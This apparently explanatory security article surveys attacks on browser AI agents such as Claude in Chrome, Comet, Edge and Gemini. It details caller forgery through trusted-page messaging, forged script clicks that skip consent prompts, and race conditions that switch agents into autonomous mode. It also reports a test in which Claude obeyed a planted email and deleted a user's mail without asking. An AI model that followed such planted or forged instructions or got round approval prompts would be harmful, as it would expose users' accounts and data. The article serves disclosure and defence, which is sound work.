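# Forged clicks and crafted links in browser AI agents: how consent prompts are bypassed

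## What a browser agent can do and who can give it orders

A browser agent is an AI assistant, built into a web browser or added as an extension, that can read web pages and act on them for the user. It opens pages, clicks, types and fills in forms inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are whole browsers with an agent inside, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's browser. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that a web page, another extension or the author of a link could start or steer such agents as though the user had given the order. Browsers have barriers that keep websites apart, and an agent has to cross some of them to be useful.

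### From the click to the inbox

Suppose a user of Claude in Chrome clicks the Claude icon in the toolbar. Chrome opens the extension's side panel beside the web page, and the user types "summarise my inbox". Scripts on the page cannot access the panel. According to Google's *chrome.sidePanel* documentation, an extension can open the panel only in response to a user action, and code in the panel can call every function that Chrome offers to extensions.

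The extension sends that sentence to the model on Anthropic's servers. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for the extension to do something, such as open a page or read it. The extension then uses the permissions it received at installation, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists. It uses "tabs" to open the mail page, "scripting" to read its text, and "debugger" to click, type and take screenshots. The extension sends the page's content back to the model as a tool result, the model writes its summary, and the side panel displays it. If the user had also asked for a reply to one of the messages, the model would have sent more tool calls to click the reply button and type.

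The model has now received both the text the user typed, in a window that websites cannot access, and messages that other people recently sent to the user.

### Origins, extensions and the shared page

Browsers decide what a page may access by its origin, meaning its scheme (HTTP or HTTPS), host and port. Pages that differ only in path share an origin, but the same host reached over HTTP and over HTTPS counts as two, as Google's *Same-origin policy* explains. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read a page from another, so a recipe site in one tab cannot read the mail open in the next. According to *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions at honest ones.

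The policy still generally lets one origin send information to another, because a ban on sending would also ban links, but it stops the sender from reading the response. An attacker's page can therefore send a request to the mail site, and for some attacks sending the request is enough.

Extensions follow different rules. An extension is an add-on program that runs in the browser with permissions that the user grants at installation, or later for optional ones. Host permissions specify the sites it may work on. Google's *Declare permissions* says they let the extension inject scripts into pages on those sites, read their cookies and make requests to them. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, which covers an older extension format, gives Chrome's warning for an extension that requests access to every site as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". The debugger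 function, which Claude uses to click and type, needs no host permission. The separation between the recipe site and the mail site therefore does not confine a browser agent. An assistant confined to one origin could not do tasks such as copying a date from an email into a calendar on another site.

An extension commonly works on a page through a content script, which is extension code that runs on the page and can read and change it. By default, according to Google's *Content scripts*, this code runs in an isolated world, where the page's scripts cannot access its JavaScript variables. A developer can instead choose the main world, the environment in which the page's own scripts run. In both cases, the page's scripts and all content scripts share one DOM, the browser's live model of the page, including its text and buttons. In *Extension foundations*, Copes warns developers that isolation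 "is not a trust boundary". If an extension inserts a button, any script on the page can find it, read its label, delete it or send it a click event. The browser marks each event with a flag, isTrusted, that distinguishes a person's click from a scripted one, but the extension's code has to check it.

Content scripts have few powers themselves. For privileged work, such as opening a tab, they send a message to the extension's background process, the service worker. It has no page of its own, and Chrome starts it when an event or message arrives and stops it when it is idle. In *Content scripts*, Copes advises developers to keep these messages small and specific and never to build a bridge that exposes the extension's functions to the page. Some bridge is often necessary, though, and Google's documentation includes sample code for one. The page posts a message to itself. The content script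 receives it, checks that it came from the same window, and forwards the text to the extension. That check excludes messages from other windows, but it cannot distinguish the site owner's code from any other code running in the same page.

### Why nobody has to steal a password

When a user logs in to a mail site, the server commonly stores a session identifier in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to that site, and the server uses the identifier to find the account. The IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a draft revision of the internet standard for cookies, describes this as "ambient authority", meaning that the browser supplies the cookie even when the party that caused the request does not know what it contains. The address of the request designates a resource and the cookie authorises access to it, so an attacker has to supply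 only the address.

Websites can defend against requests forged by other sites. A server can mark a cookie so that the browser doesn't send it with requests that start on another site, and it can require a secret token that only its own pages contain. But when a browser agent clicks "delete" on the mail page, the request comes from the mail page itself and carries both the cookie and the token, so the server has little to distinguish it from a request the user made. A login code on the user's phone does not help either, because the user has already entered it by the time the agent acts.

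Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the announcement of the full release, presents access to the user's logged-in accounts as the point of the product. Claude can work in internal dashboards and vendor portals "using your existing logins". Because anyone who can direct the agent can use every session in the profile, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends running the extension in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

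### Ask mode and autonomous mode

Much of the protection for those sessions depends on a setting. When Anthropic announced its pilot in August 2025, it named permissions as the first line of defence against malicious instructions. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, recorded the same day that Claude asked by default before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, while an experimental "autonomous mode" let it act without human intervention. The two settings were later called "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls them "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals". In plain terms, they are ask mode, in which the agent requests approval before it acts, and autonomous mode, in which it does not.

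In ask mode, what the user approves depends on the version. In the older side panel, Claude first proposes a plan listing the websites it will visit and its approach. After one click on "Approve plan", it works within those limits and asks again only for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer panel, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan, and the user can allow the action once, deny it, or allow everything on that website from then on. Approving a plan or a whole website therefore permits many actions the user has not seen.

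A third setting, "Automatically approve", is now the default in the newer panel. Before each action runs, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks it against the user's original request. Claude stops to ask the user only when something looks wrong.

In every mode, the guide requires explicit permission before Claude changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters sensitive information, and it forbids purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". But it also warns that under "Skip all approvals" nothing checks Claude's actions automatically, and it does not name the component that enforces these rules. The component matters because cleverly worded text can get the model to break a rule it learned in training, but cannot override a rule in the extension's code.

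### Hardy's compiler

The fault behind most of these attacks is much older than browser AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there, found the licence, and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging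 text.

The user had no right to write to the billing file but did not need one, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there. That check worked correctly. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the person who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which of the two it was using for a given file.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere, or to all of SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, and a request to open the billing file on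 the user's authority would "then properly fail". But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the chosen file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

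Following this paper, security engineers use "confused deputy" to mean a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority. A browser agent fits this definition closely. It holds the user's sessions as the compiler held its licence, and a request to summarise or delete mail corresponds to the file name. The mail server, like the operating system, can verify only that the request carries valid authority.

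### Three ways to misdirect an agent

In caller forgery, an attacker impersonates the caller by sending the agent an order through a channel reserved for the user. A script may click the button, or the extension may accept a message from code that it mistakes for its maker's own site. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* describes a version for Comet in which a link contains a complete instruction, and the assistant treats a click on the link as if the user had typed the instruction. The model may behave well throughout, since it does what its user appears to want.

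In a prompt injection attack, the user makes a genuine request, such as asking for a summary, but the attacker has planted instructions in something the model reads during the task, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic tested this before the 2025 pilot with an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation. Across 123 such attacks in 29 scenarios, 23.6% succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic has since reported lower success rates on a newer set of stronger attacks. Of those that reached the Claude Opus 5 model, 3.8% succeeded with no added safeguards and none with the full set; for Claude Fable 5, the figure with safeguards was 0.3%. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product,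 and they cover only attacks that use planted text.

A classifier that compares each action with the user's original request can help protect against a planted email, because the email's instructions differ from what the user asked for. It offers little protection when an attacker forges the original request, because the agent's actions will match that request even though the user never consented to it. The classifier may still stop a step that looks dangerous in itself, such as sending private data to a stranger.

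Caller forgery may also be easier to fix than prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, argues that prompt injection may never be fully curable. He writes that a language model draws no inherent line between data and instructions because it only predicts the next piece of text. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and contrasts it with the classical kind, which engineers can fix. Caller forgery mostly belongs with the classical kind, because ordinary code can often check whether a click came from a person, or a message from the right program, before any text reaches the model.

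Besides giving the agent orders, an attacker can change its permission settings. Switching the agent from ask mode to autonomous mode, or adding a site to the always-allowed list, removes the approval prompt that would have interrupted the next order, whether a script forged that order or an email planted it. Attackers can easily combine these methods, and a forged request does far more damage when no approval prompt follows it.

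At Tymshare, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. A similar check on an agent that already has access to the inbox would nearly always pass, so it can't show whether the user approved a particular action. It is more useful to check, at every step between the user's words and the agent's click, who made the request, what they asked for, and whether the user agreed to exactly that.

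## Messages trusted because of the page they come from

Claude in Chrome takes tasks that users type in the side panel, but Anthropic's website, claude.ai, can also send it tasks through a channel that Anthropic built for the demonstration new users see. To verify that such a message came from Anthropic, the extension relied on the address of the page that sent it. Between December 2025 and September 2026, researchers at several security firms got their own code running on pages with a trusted address, and the extension acted on what that code sent. Other browser agents had the same weakness.

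### How a page sends a message to an extension

Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists its parts and permissions. An optional manifest entry, externally_connectable, determines which web pages and other extensions may send the extension messages. According to Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site, the entry can hold a "matches" list of web page address patterns and an "ids" list of extension identifiers. If a developer leaves the entry out, all other extensions can send messages, but web pages cannot. If the developer adds it and lists only web pages, other extensions lose their access.

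A pattern can cover a site and all its subdomains. Chrome rejects much broader patterns, such as one for the whole web. This stops a developer from opening an extension to every website by mistake, but one permitted pattern can still cover dozens of subdomains run by different teams and suppliers.

A script on a permitted page sends a message by calling a Chrome function with the extension's identifier, which is public. Chrome delivers the message if the page's address matches one of the patterns. According to the documentation of Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions, messages from outside arrive at a separate listener. The extension's code can check the sender's address again there. Extension.js also advises developers to accept only message types on a fixed list and never to turn text from a message into code. That last rule is harder to follow in a browser agent, because the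 model turns a prompt in a message into clicks and keystrokes, so the text works much like a program.

The sender's address is reliable because Chrome supplies it and the page cannot alter it. The browser inside GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, instead accepted a page's own claim about its address, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Even when Chrome supplies the address, it identifies only the page, which can run scripts from many sources. A page on claude.ai may contain Anthropic's code, a supplier's library, code that an attacker slipped in through a bug, and a script that another extension inserted. Chrome attaches the same address to a message from any of them, because the browser treats all of the page's scripts within an origin as a single party.

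Firefox does not let web pages send messages to extensions in this way, according to *externally_connectable* in MDN's reference for web developers. Developers can relay messages through a content script instead, but that doesn't identify which script on the page sent a message either.

### ShadowPrompt

Koi, a company that sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, reported a flaw in this channel to Anthropic on 26 December 2025 and published it in March 2026 under the name ShadowPrompt. Claude in Chrome, which had more than three million users by Koi's count, accepted messages from claude.ai and all its subdomains. One type of message, meant for the onboarding demonstration, carried a prompt. The extension passed that prompt straight to Claude, which treated it as the user's request. An attacker therefore needed only a way to run a script on one of those sites.

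Koi found one in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Anthropic gets its CAPTCHAs from a supplier, Arkose Labs, which hosts the components on a subdomain of claude.ai. The wildcard in the extension's pattern therefore let the supplier's code send prompts just as Anthropic's own site could. Most of the components Koi examined were sound. But the address of one contained a version number, and when Koi's researcher tried lower numbers, he or she found an old version still online, with a flaw that the current one lacked.

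The old component didn't check where messages came from, so any website that embedded it could replace the text displayed in the puzzle. It also inserted that text into the page as raw HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain executable code. An attacker could supply a caption containing code, and the browser would run it as part of the page. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

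When the user visited the attacker's page, the page loaded the old CAPTCHA component in an invisible frame and sent it the doctored caption. The code in the caption ran on the claude.ai subdomain and sent a prompt to the extension. Chrome found that the subdomain's address matched the manifest, and the prompt appeared in the side panel as a request from the user. Koi says that the user did not have to click or approve anything, and that its demonstration stole a token giving lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

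Chrome reported the subdomain correctly, but the extension checked it against a pattern that covered far more than the one site with a reason to send prompts. According to Koi's timeline, Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day and released a fix on 15 January 2026 that requires the sender's origin to be exactly claude.ai over HTTPS. When Koi repeated the attack three days later, the extension rejected the message as coming from an untrusted origin. Koi tells users to make sure they have version 1.0.41 or later.

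Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension remained exposed while the flawed CAPTCHA file was online. Koi reported the file to Arkose Labs on 3 February, and Arkose Labs blocked access to it on 19 February. Either fix alone stops this attack. The stricter check protects updated extensions from flaws in any subdomain, including undiscovered flaws. Blocking the file also protects outdated extensions, but only from this flaw.

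### ClaudeBleed

On 27 April 2026, more than three months after the exact-origin check was introduced, the browser security firm LayerX (since acquired by Akamai) reported another attack. LayerX published it as ClaudeBleed on 7 May, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*. The attack ran a script on claude.ai itself, so it did not need a neglected subdomain.

LayerX wrote a minimal extension with a content script for claude.ai and set the script to run in the page's main world. The script needed that setting because a content script in the isolated world sends messages to other extensions in its own extension's name, and Chrome delivers them only if the recipient's manifest allows that extension. In the main world, the script counts as part of the page, so its messages carry the claude.ai address and pass the exact-origin check. LayerX's script sent the same onboarding message that Koi had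 found, and the receiving extension again forwarded whatever prompt it contained.

With this access, LayerX had Claude share a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email on the attacker's behalf. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an external address and deleted the sent message. LayerX got past Claude's own safeguards by sending repeated confirmations and by altering the labels on the pages Claude read.

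Gispan's earlier study for the same firm, *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected*, pointed out that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini keep their prompt box in the page's DOM, where any extension with access to the page can read it or write in it. Claude in Chrome keeps its prompt box in the side panel, where other extensions' page scripts cannot reach it. By also accepting prompts in messages from claude.ai, the extension gave up much of that protection.

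LayerX stresses that its extension declared no permissions. This is accurate but could mislead, because the extension's manifest still has to name claude.ai as a site where its content script runs, and Chrome includes that access in its installation warning. The Hacker News (2026) describes the requirement more precisely as a rogue extension that can already run a script on claude.ai. This attack therefore requires considerably more than ShadowPrompt, where visiting a web page was enough.

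Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* repeats LayerX's account without testing it, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment for CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’*. LayerX says Anthropic told it on 28 April that the report duplicated an earlier one and that Anthropic had already merged a fix removing the message handler. This reply is better evidence because, if LayerX quotes it correctly, Anthropic had accepted the problem before LayerX reported it.

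### From any prompt to nine tasks

Anthropic released version 1.0.70 on 6 May. According to LayerX, Anthropic had kept the message handler and added approval requests, so that Claude asked the user before it opened a page, interacted with one or summarised its content. A rogue extension cannot click on these requests, because they appear in the side panel. But Claude's extension still accepted prompts from any script on claude.ai, and in autonomous mode Claude carried them out without asking. LayerX also found a way to start a session in that mode when the user had chosen ask mode.

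Later in May, Anthropic stopped letting outside callers supply their own prompts and made them choose from nine tasks stored in the extension. According to The Hacker News, three are practice prompts for new users and three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, the latest Google Doc with its comments, and the calendar.

The restriction removes the worst of what LayerX demonstrated, since none of the nine tasks tells Claude to send a private file to a stranger. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the list changed what callers could request, not who could make the request. Another extension could still start the Gmail task while posing as the page. The extension's author would not directly see the result, which appears in the side panel. In principle, though, an attacker could send the user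 an email with planted instructions and then trigger the task that makes Claude read it, instead of waiting for the user to ask for a summary.

Anthropic did not treat the list as a complete fix. On 21 May another security firm, Manifold Security, reported a related flaw in version 1.0.72. Anthropic closed that report because the earlier ClaudeBleed report covered the same underlying problem, and said that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, yet the code Manifold had criticised was unchanged in version 1.0.80 in July. The outlet could not determine whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic considered the remaining risk acceptable. By 14 July, Anthropic had published no advisory on Manifold's findings.

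The classifier that Anthropic introduced with the full release does not fill this gap, because reading Gmail is exactly what the forged task requests.

### GlicJack

In the Claude attacks, the trusted page could only send prompts, which worked only if a model acted on them, whereas a trusted page in Google's Chrome could directly control parts of the browser. In March 2026, the security researcher Gal Weizman publicly described how to exploit this and called the attack GlicJack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a technical account.

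Chrome's built-in panel for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, loads the same web application that anyone can open in an ordinary tab. In the panel, Chrome also connects the application to functions it lacks in a tab, which read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone. The assistant needs these functions for some of its tasks.

Weizman's extension used declarativeNetRequest, a common permission that lets an extension block or change the browser's web traffic. Ad blockers use it to block ads. According to Clubic's French report on the research, *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*, the extension first weakened the Gemini application's protections and then diverted one of the scripts the application loads. Chrome ran the attacker's script instead, as part of the Gemini page.

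Google allows extensions to insert scripts into the Gemini page in a tab, as they can with most websites. The flaw was that Chrome also let them do this to the page in the panel. A script inserted there gained all the functions Chrome had reserved for Gemini and could call them directly, without a prompt or the model's involvement. Unit 42 reports that the extension turned on the camera and microphone without the user's consent, read local files and directories, and took screenshots of any HTTPS site. It could also display a phishing page in the panel, which users have reason to trust because it belongs to the browser. The user only had to open the panel by clicking the Gemini button.

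Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in Chrome 143.0.7499.192 in early January 2026. The flaw is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-0628, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

Like ClaudeBleed, GlicJack requires a malicious extension in the victim's browser. Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers often find such attacks uninteresting for that reason, but argues that the requirement is less of a barrier than it seems. The number of malicious extensions in web stores has grown in recent years, and people can install them before the stores remove them. Attackers have also hijacked or bought legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to existing users. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has an interest in this argument because it sells a browser that it markets as protection against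 this kind of attack. Still, checking an extension carefully at installation does not protect a user if an attacker later buys it.

### BragJack

In September 2026 Weizman, by then at Forever Security, reported that the same approach worked on four more products: Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. He gave the name BragJack to the whole group of attacks, including GlicJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the design that all five products share. A component in the browser can see pages and act on them, while the model runs on the company's servers. A trusted web page connects the two, and the browser component accepts commands only from that page. Weizman's extension inserted its own code into the trusted page and issued commands from there. It needed permissions to change web pages and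 network traffic.

A browser maker can build an assistant without relying on a remote page. According to Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, Edge's Copilot relies on a privileged internal page that hosts a remote web application, whereas Brave builds its assistant, Leo, into the browser's own interface. But Leo could do less on the user's behalf than Comet's agent, so the comparison does not show that a full browser agent would be equally easy to build without a remote page.

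Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a report in the Russian computer security magazine Xakep, contrasts it with prompt injection. Prompt forcing is a form of caller forgery, since the attacker gives the agent a complete prompt directly.

The weakness in Comet resembled the one in ShadowPrompt. The agent accepted commands from several Perplexity domains, including a test domain with weaker protection than the main site. The test domain normally redirected visitors to the main site, so Weizman's extension removed the redirect and inserted a script into the page that then loaded. In his demonstration, the agent opened a mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address. Perplexity had given the agent unusually broad powers, and the extension could also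 use it to read any file on the computer.

Edge was harder to attack because its agent has a "Think" mode and a "Do" mode. According to Xakep, Weizman found a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of two events. His extension submitted a prompt just as the agent switched modes, then restored the agent's ability to act. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* adds that he got in through a marketing page that Microsoft had left online. The way into Claude in Chrome was also a marketing page, which the consulting firm Ankura (2026) describes as a trusted page that could pass prompts to the side panel.

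The attack on Chrome used the Gemini application itself, which does not fit Clubic's claim that all five attacks used a domain that the company should have taken down after internal testing. Removing forgotten pages would leave attackers fewer pages to send commands from, but the assistant must accept commands from at least one page to work, and an extension that can change that page's traffic can attack it too.

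The table lists the capabilities and bounties that Forever Security reported. A bounty is the reward a company pays a researcher for privately reporting a flaw.

| Product | What the extension could reach | CVE | Fix | Bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile; no control of the agent | CVE-2026-0628 | Chrome 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 | $7,000 |
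| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | Patched, according to Ankura; no version given | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None | Patched, according to Ankura; no version given | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None | Patched, according to Ankura; no version given | $600 |

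According to Clubic, the payments differ because companies pay more for a flaw that exposes files or a camera than for one that hijacks an agent. Microsoft's $5,000 payment for control of the agent alone does not fit that explanation well. The amounts are also a poor guide to how much a user might be harmed, because an agent with access to a logged-in mailbox can reveal more than many local files would.

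The evidence is strongest for Chrome, where Google reproduced the attack. For Edge, Microsoft confirmed a race condition in an advisory that credits Weizman and rates the flaw at 4.2 out of 10, but the details differ from his account. The advisory concerns the disclosure of file content, while Forever Security lists no access to files in Edge. It also says that the user must tap twice for the attack to work, although Microsoft scored the flaw as requiring no user interaction. The sentence about taps may be stock text, because it appears word for word in Microsoft's advisory on another race condition credited to Weizman, which was fixed in Edge's Copilot Chat on 28 August. The second advisory does not mention BragJack.

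The Hacker News points out that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that the three companies accepted the reports, but the bounty figures also come from Forever Security. Forever Security also claims that none of the five attacks needs a click, but Unit 42 reports that in Chrome the user first had to open the Gemini panel.

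No source reports that criminals have used BragJack, and Microsoft's advisory lists the Edge flaw as not exploited. Koi and LayerX describe only their own demonstrations. But the lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware. As Xakep notes, the browser's legitimate assistant carries out the attacker's instructions, and security software may have trouble telling that activity from normal use.

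## Scripted clicks accepted as the user's own

Anthropic expected users to start the nine stored tasks in Claude in Chrome by clicking a button on claude.ai. On 21 May 2026, Manifold Security reported that a script could click the button instead. The browser marked that click as scripted, but Claude in Chrome did not check the mark. In November, Forever Security described a more dangerous case, in which a script clicked the buttons Claude displays to ask for the user's approval.

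### How a browser marks a click

When someone presses a mouse button, the operating system passes the input to the browser, which works out what part of the page is under the pointer. The browser then creates a click event, an object that records details such as the position of the click, and sets its isTrusted flag to true. It also runs any listeners that apply, which are functions that developers attach to parts of a page to respond to such events. The browser also creates a trusted click event when the user selects a button with the keyboard and presses Enter. The flag shows that the browser generated the event, which usually means that a person did something, but it does not show what that person saw or intended.

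A script can click a button by calling the button's built-in click function or by building a click event and dispatching it to the button. In both cases the browser sets the event's isTrusted flag to false, and no script can change it. The script can choose the click's position and most other details, so a scripted click may otherwise look exactly like a real one.

Browsers deliver scripted clicks because websites rely on them. A photo site, for instance, may hide the browser's plain file button and click it by script when the user clicks a more attractive one. Developers also use scripted clicks to test their pages. Chrome allows a few functions, such as opening a side panel, only right after the user does something. For most other purposes, the developer who writes the listener must decide whether to accept a scripted click.

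One extension's script can trigger a click listener that another extension attached. Isolated worlds keep the extensions' variables separate, but the extensions share the page's DOM, and the browser runs every listener on a clicked element, whichever extension attached it. The event doesn't record which script dispatched it, so the receiving extension can't determine from the event whether a scripted click came from the website or from another extension.

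### Manifold's forged click

Claude in Chrome has a content script on claude.ai that listens for clicks on an onboarding button. The button carries an identifier for one of the nine tasks. When a click arrives, the listener checks that the identifier is on the list and sends the rest of the extension a message to open the side panel, with the stored prompt for that task already loaded. As The Hacker News explains, the listener never checked isTrusted, so an attacker's script could add its own button to the page, give it the expected name and a permitted task identifier, and dispatch a click to it.

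Manifold demonstrated this by pasting six lines of code into the browser's developer console on claude.ai. The log recorded isTrusted as false, so the browser had correctly marked the click as scripted, but the extension accepted it anyway.

The forged click avoids the sender checks that Anthropic had added after earlier attacks. LayerX had to make its messages come from the claude.ai page, but an attacker who forges a click does not have to send the extension a message, because Claude's own content script sends it. Nothing in the sender's address would reveal a problem. The content script is a confused deputy, because it has the authority to open the panel and used that authority for anyone who could produce a click. An ordinary content script in an isolated world could do so, and so could an attacker who found a way to run code on claude.ai without any extension.

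According to Google's documentation, an extension can open its side panel only in response to a user action. The Hacker News does not explain how a forged click satisfies that rule. Chrome's console can treat code typed into it as a user action, which may have helped in Manifold's demonstration. A hidden script might have to wait until the user had just clicked something else on the page, which would delay the attack but hardly prevent it on a site where people click constantly.

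The attacker cannot write the prompt, a limit the researchers stressed, according to the IT news site IT-Branschen. But some of the stored tasks do more than read. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one that has Claude go through the user's Gmail inbox, pick out promotional messages and click their unsubscribe links. Because the sender of an email decides where its links lead, an attacker could send the user an email that looks like advertising and then start the task, and Claude might open a page where the attacker has planted instructions. This is an inference from the description of the task, and Anthropic's defences against prompt injection might well stop those instructions.

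The attack is caller forgery, because the prompt is Anthropic's own text and the attacker forges the user's decision to run it. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, using a list of AI application risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but that label does not fit well. Manifold's results support calling it caller forgery, since the attack worked the same way whether the panel used the Opus, Sonnet or Fable model. A better model would not have helped, because the model received a legitimate prompt through the usual channel.

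### The outcome depends on the mode

Ask mode was the default when Manifold's finding became public in July 2026. In that mode, a forged click opened the panel and loaded the Gmail task, but the user had to click an approval box before Claude read any mail. The box appeared in the side panel, where the script couldn't reach it. In autonomous mode, Claude ran the task immediately without showing an approval box.

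Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 ("high") in ask mode and 9.6 ("critical") in autonomous mode on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws that runs to 10. In ask mode, the attack still needs the user's approval, but a user who is already on Claude's website may see nothing odd in Claude's panel offering one of Claude's own tasks.

Several press reports did not clearly distinguish ask mode from autonomous mode. OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* described the flaws as letting an extension trigger Claude "without any genuine click or approval from the victim". That is true only in autonomous mode. In ask mode, the script can forge the click that loads the task, but the user must click to approve it. The opening of Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue extension read Gmail* said that an extension could trick Claude into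 handing over Gmail, Docs and Calendar data, but did not mention the approval box. TechRadar gave both scores correctly but wrote that "any browser extension" could trigger the tasks, when the extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai.

Malwarebytes combined Manifold's finding with ClaudeBleed and warned that a rogue extension could have Claude send email in the user's name. LayerX demonstrated this, but before Anthropic introduced the list of tasks. Malwarebytes' main advice was still sound. It recommended turning off "Act without asking" and removing any extensions the user does not fully trust. Turning off the setting restores the approval box, although the forged click can still open the panel.

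Anthropic changed the default the following month. Hall (2026) reported in *Claude’s Chrome side panel is now a full Cowork session* that on 12 August the company rebuilt the side panel around Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* lists "Automatically approve" as the default for this panel. In this setting, a classifier screens each action.

If a script can still start a task in the new panel, this default removes much of the protection users had in July, because nothing obvious would lead the classifier to stop a task that Anthropic itself wrote. The 7.7 score describes a setting that a new user would now have to select. It is harder to establish whether the attack still works at all.

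### Eight releases with the same code

Manifold sent Anthropic two reports on 21 May, one about the forged click and one about a permission setting in the panel's address. Malwarebytes wrote that the company closed both "as resolved", but according to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the first as a problem it was already tracking under ClaudeBleed and the second as informative.

On 7 July, Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with the version it had first reported, which was eight releases older, and found that the click listener was byte-for-byte identical. Ax Sharma, the Manifold researcher who found the flaw, argued that the fix needed one additional line of code.

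The Hacker News checked Manifold's claim by downloading version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacking it and reading all 90 of its JavaScript files. It found that the onboarding listener responded to any matching click without checking isTrusted. This is the strongest evidence for the flaw because it does not depend on a company that sells AI security. It confirms that the check was missing, but it does not show a complete theft of someone's mail. Manifold's published demonstration also concerned the trigger. As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found no entry for the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities.

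Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to all paid plans on 26 August. The announcement describes better defences against prompt injection but does not mention forged clicks. The next day, Anthropic's help centre and the Chrome Web Store page still described the extension as a beta, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos*.

The flaw was present in the release that was current in July. As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced a repair of the click listener, and the published inspections stop at version 1.0.80, which predates the new panel. Anthropic may since have added the missing line without saying so, removed the listener along with the old onboarding process, or left the code as it was.

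### ThisBash: a script that clicks "Allow"

In ask mode, Manifold's attack stopped at the approval box because the script could not reach it. Claude Dispatch lacked that protection. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, whose agent can work with files and run commands on their computer. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could also send such tasks. A script that another extension ran on claude.ai could therefore give the desktop agent orders in the user's name. This was possible even though the website showed no link to Dispatch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

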